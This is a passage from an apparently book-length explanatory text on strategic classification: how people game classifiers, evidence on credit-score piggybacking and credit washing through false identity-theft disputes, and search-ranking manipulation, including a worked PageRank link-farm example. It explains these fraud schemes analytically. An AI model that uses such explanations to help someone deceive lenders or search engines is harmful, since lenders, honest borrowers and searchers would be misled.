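Hardt and colleagues tried the separable version on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post tips about local places. The dataset had 7,076 tips, half of them spam. They used the 15 of 60 features that best separated spam from the rest, and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues based the cost of each change on its effect on the spammer's income. Deleting a link takes no effort, but a message meant to spread the link is useless without it. They therefore set a cost of 1 per standard deviation for removing links, phone numbers or contact details, and for posting on places with lower ratings. Gaining followers also cost 1. Using more words or capital letters cost 0.1, since a spammer loses nothing by it. They describe the exact values as rather arbitrary.

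For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, and let simulated spammers respond to each classifier. To make the test harder for their own method, they gave it inaccurate costs, adding random noise and leaving out a term that raised the cost of large changes. The strategy-robust classifier was still more accurate than the standard one, even when spammers were willing to change their messages only a little. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as one more hard-to-fake feature did better over a wide range of conditions.

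This is good evidence that the method doesn't need exact costs, but we can learn little from it about real spammers, because a formula altered the tips rather than the spammers themselves. The formula was based on the assumption that spammers choose their best response.

### Earlier and later versions of the game

Models in which the classifier moves first predate the Jury and Contestant game. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied the idea to email. The filter commits to a model, then a single follower, representing all senders, honest and abusive, alters the whole stream of messages. The cost of altering it is the squared distance between the old and new messages. The paper also considers a game in which both sides move at once, but that game's predictions hold only if spammers know nothing about the filter, and they can learn about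 it by probing.

A squared distance is not separable, so the efficient algorithm does not apply. Training the filter then means solving an optimisation problem with the senders' problem nested inside it, and Brückner and Scheffer note that such nested problems are NP-hard even in their simplest form. They add mathematical conditions under which standard software can find a solution that no small adjustment would improve. Hardt and colleagues replace the single follower with individuals who each decide about their own case, and prove guarantees for people outside the training sample.

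Both models assume that the rule-maker has data from before anyone gamed and knows what gaming costs. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, drop both assumptions. People arrive one at a time, and each may have different costs. The rule-maker publishes a rule, sees only the features that the person chose to present, and then learns whether the person was really qualified. It never finds out what the original features were. If $\ell_t(\beta)$ is the loss on person $t$ after that person has responded to rule $\beta$, and $\beta_t$ is the rule actually in force, then the shortfall after $n$ people is

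$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t(\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t(\beta).$$

The second term is calculated for the best single rule in hindsight, and accounts for how people would have responded differently to that rule. Dong and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose average shortfall per person shrinks towards zero. A rule-maker can therefore learn to cope with gaming by trial and error, without measuring its cost directly.

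The guarantee has three conditions. First, the cost of a change must grow faster than its size, so the school's constant cost of 0.1 per point would not qualify. Second, the rule-maker must learn whether each person was truly qualified, including those it turned away. An email provider can come close by checking a sample of messages, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Third, Dong and colleagues assume that only unqualified people game the rule. They made this assumption because a filter that is optimal when everyone games might work only if honest senders also disguise their email.

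### Costs that change with the rule

To choose the threshold of 80, the school had to know how much each added point costs an applicant. If the cost is actually 0.2, applicants can add only 10 points, and the school wrongly rejects everyone whose score before gaming was between 60 and 70. If it is 0.05, the school admits everyone who started above 40 and is no better off than it was with a threshold of 60. Trial and error can correct such mistakes if the cost stays the same. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) instead models a firm whose current choice of classifier affects the later cost of gaming in ways the firm can't fully predict.

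Markets are one reason costs might depend on the rule. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, point to the billion-dollar SAT preparation business, which exists because colleges use the scores. In their model, firms sell features and set prices to maximise revenue. The price of each feature is then proportional to its weight in the classifier, and raising the threshold has limited effect because sellers adjust their prices.

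The school example gives an extreme version of this. Suppose one firm sells points that cost it nothing to produce, and every applicant will spend up to 2. The firm's customers are the applicants close enough to the threshold to afford the points they need. Because applicants are evenly spread, the average customer spends 1 whatever the price, so the firm earns most by cutting the price until everyone below the threshold can afford to reach it. That price is about 0.033 a point with a threshold of 60 and 0.025 with a threshold of 80. Everyone gets in either way, so raising the threshold doesn't change who is admitted.

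In practice, people have different budgets. Sommer and colleagues find that when unqualified people hold most of the money, sellers set prices that those people can afford, and accuracy falls. A classifier can be accurate in such a market only if the people it is meant to accept are richer than the rest, so training for accuracy tends to favour people with larger budgets. These results come from theory and experiments with simulated markets.

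Hossain and colleagues reach a different conclusion about demand. In their model, gaming by others makes gaming harder for everyone. They argue that books will become more expensive if every parent buys them to impress a school. A university may not notice one applicant who falsely claims to be top of the class, but it may start auditing if many do. Which effect is stronger probably depends on supply, since a company can sell an online course to any number of students but only one student can be top of the class.

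Once people affect one another, a rule-maker can no longer work out each person's best response separately. It has to find an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing their own features while everyone else's stay the same. There may be several equilibria, and then the rule alone does not determine who is accepted. Hossain and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium, and that a computer can find it efficiently, if the harm between any two people is symmetric and costs grow smoothly in a particular way. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) studies another kind of dependence, in which people imitate their peers.

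### Changes that are real

The Jury and Contestant game treats all changes as gaming. If the points that applicants gained in the school example reflected real learning, the right threshold would be 60. Applicants between 40 and 60 would study until they reached 60 and would deserve their places, so the share of qualified applicants would rise from 40% to 60%. A threshold of 80 would also produce no mistakes, but no unqualified applicant would find it worth the effort to improve.

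Shrivastava and colleagues model responses that can make someone qualified. They show that, with a single feature, the most accurate threshold is at least as high as the one that ignores gaming and no higher than the one that treats every change as gaming. They also prove that a rule-maker who can't tell how much of the change is real will be at least as accurate assuming that all of it is gaming as ignoring gaming. That guarantee applies to the ideal versions of the two rules, and trained versions can behave differently. On US census data about income, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 40.6% after people responded, compared with 19.5% for one that treated all change as gaming and 6.4% for one that allowed for improvement. On data about law students, the rates were 5.3%, 30.1% and 4.7%, so treating all change as gaming led to far more errors than ignoring gaming. The responses and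 improvements in these tests were simulated.

### Do people find their best response?

The game also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people will still try to manipulate a classifier they can't see. Experiments can test whether people respond well even to a rule they can see.

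In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant had 10 hours to divide between parts of a relative's college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. A bar chart accurately showed how much weight an AI system gave each part. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1. Participants saw either two or four parts, with weights that were either similar or clearly unequal.

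| Parts of the application | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With unequal weights, most people spread their hours too evenly. The best plan was to spend 8 hours on the most important part, but participants spent an average of 2.1 hours too few on it when there were two parts and 4.1 too few when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important part, although the best plan was to spend none on it.

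The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of unequal weights. With similar weights, many different plans were equally good, so people could find one without much thought, whereas with two unequal parts only one plan was best. The participants also had nothing at stake and typically finished the survey in under six minutes. A family preparing a real application would take longer and might hire a consultant. The window tax suggests that people respond quite precisely when a rule has one feature and a clear threshold, since so many householders stopped at exactly nine windows. The experiment suggests that they do much worse when they have to weigh several features against each other, even when they can see the weights.

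Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that clumsy gaming can be worse for the rule-maker than skilful gaming. In the school example, suppose that only a share $s$ of the applicants who would gain by buying points manage to do so. With a threshold of 60, the school wrongly admits that share of the unqualified applicants between 40 and 60, so its error is $20s$ per cent. With a threshold of 80, it wrongly rejects the qualified applicants between 60 and 80 who fail to buy enough points, so its error is $20(1-s)$ per cent. The higher threshold is better only if more than half of these applicants respond as they should in theory. If nobody games, the school rejects half of the qualified applicants by using the higher threshold.

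Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this mistake over-defence. They call the opposite mistake under-defence, which occurs when people go further than a rational person would, for example because they overrate a small chance of success. On a credit dataset, a classifier trained to expect rational applicants was 76.1% accurate when applicants were rational but only 69.5% accurate when they had psychological biases. A classifier trained to expect the biases was 82.4% accurate on the biased applicants. Its advantage is not surprising, because these applicants were also simulated, using the same psychological theory that the classifier relied on. When applicants were rational, the classifier trained to expect biases did slightly worse than the standard strategic classifier on three of the six datasets.

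How well people respond may also change as they get help from language models. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the usual best-response formulas with the behaviour of simulated applicants who ask a language model how to divide their effort. If the advice is good, the mistakes that Ebrahimi and colleagues observed could become less common, and Hardt and colleagues' assumption of a perfect best response would become more realistic.

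## How do borrowers raise credit scores without becoming safer borrowers?

Most tests of strategic classification use simulated people, but American credit scores show how real people respond to a partly published rule when a mortgage depends on it. The obvious way to raise a score is to pay debts on time, which lenders don't object to. Two other methods, piggybacking and credit washing, have become small industries. In piggybacking, a borrower joins someone else's old credit card account in name only and acquires its history. In credit washing, a borrower falsely blames a debt on identity theft to have it removed from their credit record.

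### What a credit score measures

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of how Americans borrow and repay. Lenders buy reports from them, and a scoring model turns each report into a number. The best known is the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and was developed by Fair Isaac, a company now also called FICO. Scores rank people by the risk that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. They depend only on what is in the credit report, unlike the phone-based scores that some lenders use in Kenya. Lenders sort the results into bands such as subprime, near-prime and prime, so a small gain can matter a great deal to someone just below a threshold.

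FICO publishes its features in broad groups. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), payment history explains 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and the mix of credit types and the amount of new credit 10% each. "Amounts owed" includes utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit limits that is in use. "Length of credit history" includes the average age of the accounts.

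Some of these features are hard to game. A borrower can add good months to a payment record only by paying, which is very close to the behaviour the score predicts, and nobody can make their first credit card older than it is. Piggybacking avoids both limits by adding another person's record to the borrower's, and credit washing avoids the first by deleting part of the borrower's own record.

Conventional scores may also rely on account age more than they need to. *Credit Scores* compares them with a machine-learning model that predicts the same kind of default from the same reports. In that model's rankings, length of history explains 9% of the variation instead of 15%, and new credit explains 3% instead of 10%. The comparison does not measure gaming directly, but borrowers presumably gain less from renting an old account when a model gives less weight to account age.

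### Why a stranger's account could count

An authorized user is someone, typically the cardholder's spouse or child, who is allowed to use an account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?* that scoring models came to count authorized-user accounts because of a rule against discrimination.

In the 1970s, married women complained to the Federal Reserve Board that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts under the husband's name alone. The Board responded with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Under the regulation, a lender that reports an account to a bureau must also report it for a spouse who is an authorized user. When that spouse applies for credit, the lender must consider the account's history if it is available. The Board reasoned that a wife who helped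 run the household's finances had often helped create the good record.

Regulation B does not require any of this for children, friends or strangers. But lenders generally reported every authorized user without recording which ones were spouses, so the designers of scoring models counted everyone to be sure of including the spouses. FICO traditionally gave these accounts as much weight as a person's own. The bureaus also copied the account's entire history to the new user's report, so someone who joined a 16-year-old account could have 16 years of history on their next report.

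In 2007 companies began to sell the service of adding strangers to cardholders' accounts. The customer paid a fee, and the company found a willing cardholder with a good record, who got part of the money. The customer couldn't spend anything because he or she received neither a card nor the account number. The Los Angeles Times' *Doling out cash for better credit* described a 37-year-old estate agent in Florida who wanted a mortgage on a $449,000 house and paid $1,800 to raise his score almost overnight. He blamed his low score on two forgotten phone bills and identity theft, so he might have seen the purchase as a way to correct an error.

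A rented account can be worth that much when the borrower has little credit history of their own. Someone whose only card is a year old, with a $1,000 limit and an $800 balance, has an average account age of one year and a utilisation of 80%. Adding a 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance raises the average age to eight and a half years and cuts utilisation to 5%. The borrower still owes the $800 and is no more able to repay it. For someone who already has ten accounts with an average age of ten years, adding the same account raises the average by only about six months.

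### How FICO and the authorities responded

Fair Isaac promised to change its model after the Associated Press asked about the trade. In Builder's *Credit Piggybacking Fraud*, a company spokesman called the service clearly fraudulent and said its only purpose was to deceive lenders. Fair Isaac first planned the simplest remedy, which was to ignore all authorized-user accounts. But that would also have taken away the credit history that Regulation B was meant to secure for spouses. The company settled for a new version of the score that gave these accounts less weight. VantageScore, a rival, left them out altogether.

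Each lender decides when to adopt a new version of a score, so the old version stays in use at some lenders. An advocate of piggybacking made this point in CU Times' *Help for consumers firm openly advocates piggy backing credit scores* (2007) and called the end of the practice a myth. An executive who handled cards for credit unions was less worried, telling CU Times that card issuers looked at many scoring techniques, so a higher FICO score alone might not change their decision.

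The legal response was slow. Nevada treated paid piggybacking as illegal and warned that consumers could face criminal charges, but by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against the sellers. It later brought a case against BoostMyScore, a Denver company, alleging in part that the company could not support its claims about how much scores would rise. That allegation concerned harm to customers, not to lenders.

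Those customers may well have overpaid. FICO ran simulations in support of an FTC case against a credit repair firm, and found that adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring reports rarely lifted scores into the 700s quickly. FICO has an interest in saying its score is hard to game, but data from the loan marketplace LendingTree also suggest the method is unreliable. Among about 5,000 people with scores between 620 and 659 who became authorized users, the average score fell by 18 points from one month before they joined an account to three months after. High utilisation seemed to be the main reason. Most of these people had probably joined a relative's account rather than choosing one to raise their score. The figures also lack a comparison group, and people may join a relative's account when their own finances are getting worse.

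### What the Federal Reserve simulated

Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board tested piggybacking on a much larger scale, using a nationally representative sample of about 300,000 TransUnion records from June 2003, updated at the end of 2004. They had no access to commercial scoring models, so they used one that Federal Reserve staff had built by imitating the industry's methods. It predicted whether a person would fall 90 days behind within 18 months. Its scores were ranks, so a score of 25 meant that a quarter of people scored the same or lower. A gain of 20 therefore means moving past a fifth of the population, not gaining 20 FICO points.

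Of the 232,467 people whose records the model could score, 35% were already authorized users on at least one account. These accounts raised their users' scores by only 0.49 points on average, and the median change was zero. These figures don't show how much a paying customer could gain, because ordinary authorized users had not picked their accounts for quality, as a paying customer would.

Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to everyone's record. It dated from March 1987, had a limit of $15,000 and a balance of $1, and showed no late payments. Its age and limit were both at the 90th percentile of real accounts, so the results are close to the most a buyer could hope for. The average gain was 6.9 points, but it depended heavily on how much was already in the record.

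| Accounts already in the record | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| More than 10 | 53.7 | 3.5 |

People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained the most, 22.4 points from an average of 37.9. More than a quarter of the roughly 56,000 borrowers with subprime scores moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime.

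A rented account rarely lifted people with bad records over such a threshold, although the sellers advertised to them. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies reached near-prime, compared with 46.8% of subprime borrowers who had just one or two accounts. The rented account adds history to a sparse record, but any missed payments stay on it. This is consistent with FICO's simulations. Piggybacking therefore mostly helps people with little credit history look like people with an extensive one.

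The study does not show how common the practice was. Avery and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to identify buyers from the bureaus' data because a rented account looks the same in the file as a mother's account, which is also why models counted rented accounts.

### What dropping these accounts would cost

If scorers cannot tell rented accounts from family ones, they could stop counting both. Avery and colleagues estimated the cost by rebuilding their model without any authorized-user accounts and comparing how well the two versions predicted repayment on newly opened accounts. One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard one in the industry. Let $F_{\text{bad}}(s)$ be the share of accounts that went bad whose holders had scored $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{good}}(s)$ the same share among the accounts that stayed good. Then

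$$KS = 100 \times \max_s \left[F_{\text{bad}}(s) - F_{\text{good}}(s)\right].$$

A model that separated good accounts from bad ones perfectly would get 100, and a useless one would get close to zero. The version with authorized-user accounts got 57.1, and the version without them got 57.0. A figure of about 57 could mean, for example, that 75% of bad accounts but only 18% of good ones fell below some credit score.

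The loss was larger for people with short or thin records, because the model had little other information about them. The change also lowered their scores the most. Authorized users with such records lost an average of 4 to 5 points, compared with 0.3 points for authorized users overall.

Authorized-user accounts probably help predict credit risk because families share money. A daughter whose father pays his card on time may be able to ask him for help, or may have learned her habits from him. A wife who is formally only a user may be the one who pays the bill. None of this applies to a stranger who has paid to be added to the account. The account is therefore a reasonable proxy for a relative's credit risk but useless for a stranger's, and the credit report does not record how the user and the account holder are related.

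The measured loss of 0.1 comes from data that end in 2004, three years before firms began selling authorized-user accounts. It therefore reflects how much these accounts improved accuracy when nearly all of them represented real relationships. As more strangers buy them, a scorer would lose less accuracy by ignoring authorized-user accounts.

The original reason for counting authorized-user accounts had also become weaker. Married women in the sample averaged 16.69 accounts of their own, and married men averaged 16.72. Authorized-user accounts explained only slightly more than a tenth of the gap between their average scores, and the women's scores would have been marginally higher without those accounts. Avery and colleagues suggested that regulators and the industry might reconsider the rules. But they also noted a compromise they had not tested, to keep counting the accounts but treat them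 differently from a person's own.

### Young people with borrowed histories

The sellers charged to have someone added to a credit card as an authorized user, but parents can add their own children for free. According to *Becoming Credit Visible*, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus), 9.6% of consumers' credit records began when the person became an authorized user. Few parents who do this are trying to deceive a lender, and many want to teach a teenager how to use a card, but the teenager's score benefits whatever the motive.

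Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied authorized users in 16 years of credit data, the personal finance site Money (2026) reported. About 16% of 21-year-olds are authorized users on someone else's credit account, nearly twice the share in 2010. Those who joined a family member's account entered the credit market with scores about 30 points higher than others of their age. The gain ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. On the same scale, people in their twenties typically score around 680.

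With the extra points, authorized users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get approval for a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers roughly estimate that a score 30 points higher saves a borrower about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000, and about $340 on a five-year car loan of $25,000.

The researchers then compared authorized users with people who had earned the same initial score themselves. The authorized users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. If a borrowed year of history were as informative as an earned one, the two groups would have fallen behind equally often. After a few years the authorized users' scores had fallen to match their behaviour better, but many had already taken out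 loans on better terms.

This seems to contradict Avery and colleagues, who found that models predict slightly better with authorized-user accounts than without them. The two results fit together if a family account says something about a young borrower, but less than an account of their own would. A model that ignores it throws away information, while a model that gives it full weight overrates the borrower. FICO's decision to reduce the weight looks sensible in that light, though the gains that the Rice and Wisconsin researchers measured suggest that the scores in their data still gave borrowed histories too much credit. (The Federal Reserve sample also covers all ages, and half of it was over 40 or so.)

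Access to a good borrowed history is uneven. In the Federal Reserve sample, 39.5% of white people and 19.9% of Black people were authorized users. *Born to be Subprime*, by Bach, Campa and colleagues, finds that inheriting a parent's credit history significantly raises a young person's first score, and that first scores have lasting effects on who has a mortgage or a credit card. Whether or not this counts as gaming, children whose parents borrow on good terms start with higher scores than other children who would repay just as reliably.

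### Disputing debts that are real

Credit washing relies on a protection for victims of identity theft. If a thief takes out a loan in someone's name and never repays it, the victim's score falls, and they could lose a home or a job during a slow investigation. US law therefore generally gives a credit bureau four business days to block the item once it has a formal identity-theft report, proof of the person's identity and their statement that the debt is not theirs. Once blocked, the item no longer affects the score.

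A borrower can fraudulently deny having taken out a loan to get a default on it blocked from their credit file. The bureau can refuse or reverse the block, but it first has to discover that the claim is false. Some credit repair companies file disputes in bulk for paying clients. If a client applies for a loan while a true default is missing from the file, the lender sees a score that does not reflect that default. Borrowers can combine this method with piggybacking, which adds good history to the file. Fraudsters use similar techniques to build records for people who do not exist.

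Improving the scoring model would not prevent credit washing, because the model correctly scores a report from which someone has removed the evidence. A credit washer has to persuade the bureau to believe a dispute. Like the New York teachers who changed exam scores after students had written their answers, credit washers manipulate the record rather than the behaviour it describes.

### The bureaus' account and the evidence against it

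People whose direct disputes with the credit bureaus fail often turn next to the CFPB, because it forwards their complaints to the bureaus and publishes data on the replies. In a public letter in July 2025, Experian argued that the vast majority of recent complaints to the CFPB about credit reports were illegitimate. The other bureaus have also blamed credit repair companies, and a CFPB spokesperson agreed that these companies and bots had flooded its complaint system.

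ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation, analysed those data and found that the bureaus had become much less likely to resolve complaints in the consumer's favour. Experian did so for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Between January 2025 and late February 2026, more than 2.7 million complaints about credit reports ended without relief.

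A flood of false complaints could in principle explain why a lower share ended in relief, if the bureaus had become better at spotting credit washing. But Equifax showed no similar decline, although it collects the same kind of data on largely the same population and so should have received many of the same false complaints. Unlike the other bureaus, Equifax had signed a settlement with the CFPB days before the change of administration in January 2025. It paid $15 million and agreed to reform its handling of disputes under continuing supervision. Soon afterwards a new acting director halted most of the agency's work. The pattern suggests that the bureaus' willingness to correct reports depended on enforcement at least as much as on the honesty of the complaints. It is not proof, since relief does not show that a complaint was true, and a bureau under supervision may approve some false ones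 to be safe.

Some rejected disputes clearly concerned real errors. ProPublica describes an accountant in Colorado whose score fell by about 85 points because her report included her former husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she was not responsible for it. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she sent the evidence by certified mail, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the letter had come from her. Presumably a filter against third-party disputes had blocked her letter, even though she had written it herself and the error was real.

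Errors are also common enough to cause many honest disputes. In an FTC study published in 2013, about a thousand consumers reviewed their credit reports with an adviser. One in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. For about one in twenty participants, the correction raised their score enough to move them into a lower-risk category. The study is old and doesn't measure what share of today's disputes are genuine. But even if 90% of the 2.7 million unsuccessful complaints were false, 270,000 justified ones would remain, some of them repeat complaints from the same people.

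Separating legitimate disputes from attempts to game the score takes work. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 employees handling disputes over 38 million items, or nearly 900 items per employee per working day. The company says it has since hired more but will not say how many. At that pace nobody can read a letter from a loan manager, so the bureau has to rely on proxies that are quick to check, such as whether a letter looks like the work of a credit repair company. The CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns.

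The CFPB responded in 2026 by making it harder to complain. A week after receiving a letter from the industry's lobbying group, it added three notices that consumers must click through before they file. The notices warn that a bureau may ignore anyone who has not first disputed the item with it directly. The agency had previously said that companies could not reliably verify whether a consumer had done this. The lobbying group considers the notices necessary because of widespread misuse. The notices will probably deter a hurried person with one real error more than a company whose business is filing complaints. They also shift disputes into the bureaus' internal systems, and the bureaus publish no figures on how many consumers get help there.

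### When people learn their score

Bambauer and Zarsky count careful card use as gaming when people do it to raise a credit score, but Cofone and Strandburg do not. Experiments can help settle this disagreement.

In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman report a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. They sent some borrowers messages saying that their FICO scores were available to view. These borrowers then made significantly fewer late payments than the control group, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, so the messages may have worked partly by correcting people who thought their credit was better than it was.

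This result favours Cofone and Strandburg because the higher scores came with better repayment, which the lender wanted. Random assignment means that the messages caused both. However, Homonoff and colleagues told people about their scores without teaching them the scoring formula. Borrowers who learn that paying on time raises their score may respond differently from borrowers who learn that renting an old account does.

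A credit-builder loan is a closer test because its main purpose is to create a credit record. The borrower makes monthly payments first and receives the money at the end, while the lender reports each payment to the bureaus. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (2023), Burke and colleagues randomly encouraged some credit union members to take out such a loan. On average, this made no difference to whether people had a score or how high it was. People without existing loans did better, but those who already had debts did worse, probably because the extra monthly payment made it harder to keep up with the others.

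Under Miller, Milli and Hardt's definition, the credit-builder loan led to improvement for some borrowers and the reverse for others. It did little to mislead lenders. Scores predicted repayment as well as before, and taking the loan was itself a useful signal because borrowers who took it tended to be better risks. Missing payments on the loan worsens a borrower's record, so it is a poor tool for someone who only wants to look reliable.

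### Signals that someone has to stand behind

Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones (2026) show in *Building Credit Histories* that opening a second credit card can give lenders accurate information about a borrower, even though it looks like gaming because the card makes nobody more careful with money. They studied people whose first credit account was at most six months old. When such a borrower opened another card, the original lender usually raised the limit on the first one, and by more than for borrowers who opened no new card. The increase came almost as soon as the new card appeared on the credit report, before the borrower had made any payments on it.

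One explanation is that lenders have different information about the same person. One may know about a borrower's bank transactions and another about their rent. A lender with favorable information is more likely to offer a card, so when a borrower takes one, other lenders can infer that the issuer found something favorable. A borrower may accept the card purely to send this signal, but it is still informative.

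The data fit this fairly well. Borrowers who opened another card were more likely to become delinquent later, as expected of people with more credit to use. But among those borrowers, the risk was lower when the new card had a higher limit, which suggests that the new lender considered the borrower creditworthy. Kovrijnykh and colleagues distinguish this behavior from doctoring a credit score, and point out that opening a card can lower the score.

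The new lender loses money if it misjudges the borrower. In a piggybacking deal, the cardholder collects a fee for adding a stranger to the account and risks little, because the stranger never gets a card. The credit report shows an additional account in both cases, but only the lender has risked money on its judgement of the borrower.

### Scores that make themselves come true

Credit scores measure a borrower's risk, but they also help determine the interest rate the borrower pays. A higher rate makes a debt harder to repay, so a low score could cause some of the defaults it predicts.

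*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) isolates the effect of the score itself by comparing people on either side of a cutoff in a scoring rule. When someone applies for credit, the lender's request for their report is recorded as an inquiry, which lowers their score. To let people shop around, the rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. Two inquiries 14 days apart therefore count as one, while two inquiries 15 days apart count as two. The reports are otherwise alike, and there is little reason to expect people on either side of the cutoff to differ in how reliably they repay.

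The additional inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier serious blemishes. That is a large effect for five points, and it presumably comes mostly from borrowers who were close to some lender's threshold. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with blemished records. Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth studied an online lending marketplace after a regulatory change in March 2020. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, they also found that changes in a score affect default when the underlying record stays the same.

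This makes it harder to separate gaming from improvement. Suppose a borrower with an old default learns of the 14-day rule and submits all their loan applications within a fortnight. Most people would call this a harmless trick, since the borrower is no more careful or better paid than before. But the result implies that the borrower is now less likely to default, which makes the trick an improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition.

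A higher score might itself prevent some defaults, but probably not for most piggybackers. The people who gain most from a borrowed history have short records with few blemishes, and Duarte and Fonseca found no effect on default among people with clean records. The young authorized users in the Rice and Wisconsin study had higher scores and better loan terms than their peers, but defaulted more often than their scores implied. A few more points might prevent a default among borrowers with blemished records, but in the Federal Reserve simulation a rented account seldom moved people with repeated recent delinquencies into a better score band. A credit washer with a true default on file is in the group that could benefit, but the evidence comes from a five-point change. Removing a default could raise a score by far more, and might let the borrower take on loans they cannot afford at any interest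 rate.

Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, those caused by its own scores, if it aimed to forecast each person's chance of default accurately, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from everyone else. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 borrowers with blemished records would default if their scores were five points higher, but 232 default with their actual scores. The 32 additional defaults improve the model's measured ability to separate defaulters from others, as given by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, because they all occur among people with low scores. They also make its forecasts less accurate, probably because outcomes become harder to predict as the default rate moves closer to one half.

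## How do websites manipulate search rankings and AI answers?

Websites compete with one another as well as with the search engine, because only one page can come first in a list of results. One borrower's good credit score, by contrast, takes nothing away from other borrowers. The search engine is meant to rank pages by how useful they are to the person searching, but it estimates usefulness partly from the words on a page, which the website's owner writes, and the links to it, which the owner can buy.

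### From counting words to counting links

In the mid-1990s, search engines ranked pages largely by their words. A page that often mentions cheap flights is probably about cheap flights, so this worked well until website owners noticed that they could raise their rankings simply by adding words. Some filled their pages with popular search terms, often in white text on a white background so that visitors would not see them. Google still lists both practices in its spam policies, as keyword stuffing and hidden text.

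A better formula can remove much of the reward for repetition. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that researchers still use as a baseline, gives a word that appears $f$ times on a page of average length a weight of about

$$\frac{2.2f}{f+1.2}.$$

One mention of a word gives a weight of 1, ten mentions give 1.96, and the weight can't exceed 2.2 however often the word appears. But the site's owner chooses every word on the page and can make the page match almost any search.

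Links looked harder to fake because other people make them. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, described PageRank, which treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. A vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and a page with many links splits its vote between them. If $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, and the sum covers every page that links to $p$, then

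$$PR(p) = (1-d) + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}.$$

Brin and Page usually set $d$ to 0.85. The scores depend on one another, so a computer starts with a guess and recalculates them all until they stop changing. A page's score roughly reflects how often someone would land on it by clicking a random link 85% of the time and jumping to a random page the other 15%.

Suppose no links lead to a shop's page, so its score is 0.15. A rival has earned links from three established pages, each with a score of 10 and five outgoing links. Each page's link to the rival adds 0.85 × 10 ÷ 5 = 1.7, bringing the rival's score to 5.25. The shop's owner can overtake the rival by creating 41 pages that contain only a link to the shop.

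| Page | Links leading to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | three established pages | 5.25 |
| Shop | none | 0.15 |
| Shop | 41 empty pages | 5.38 |
| Shop | 41 empty pages, and the shop links back to each | 19.38 |

The scheme raises the shop's score without improving the shop, because the formula gives every page a base score of 0.15 and an empty page can pass most of that on. Linking back to the empty pages raises the shop's score further because they return most of what they receive.

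One link from an established page is worth as much as 13 empty pages, so the owners of established pages could sell links. Links had been a good proxy for usefulness because people usually linked to a page only because they found it useful. Once links could bring in customers, some people made them for money. Google has long combined PageRank with many other signals, whose weights it keeps secret. Brin and Page had already described one of these signals, the clickable text of a link, which helps a search engine work out what the linked page is about.

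### J.C. Penney's links

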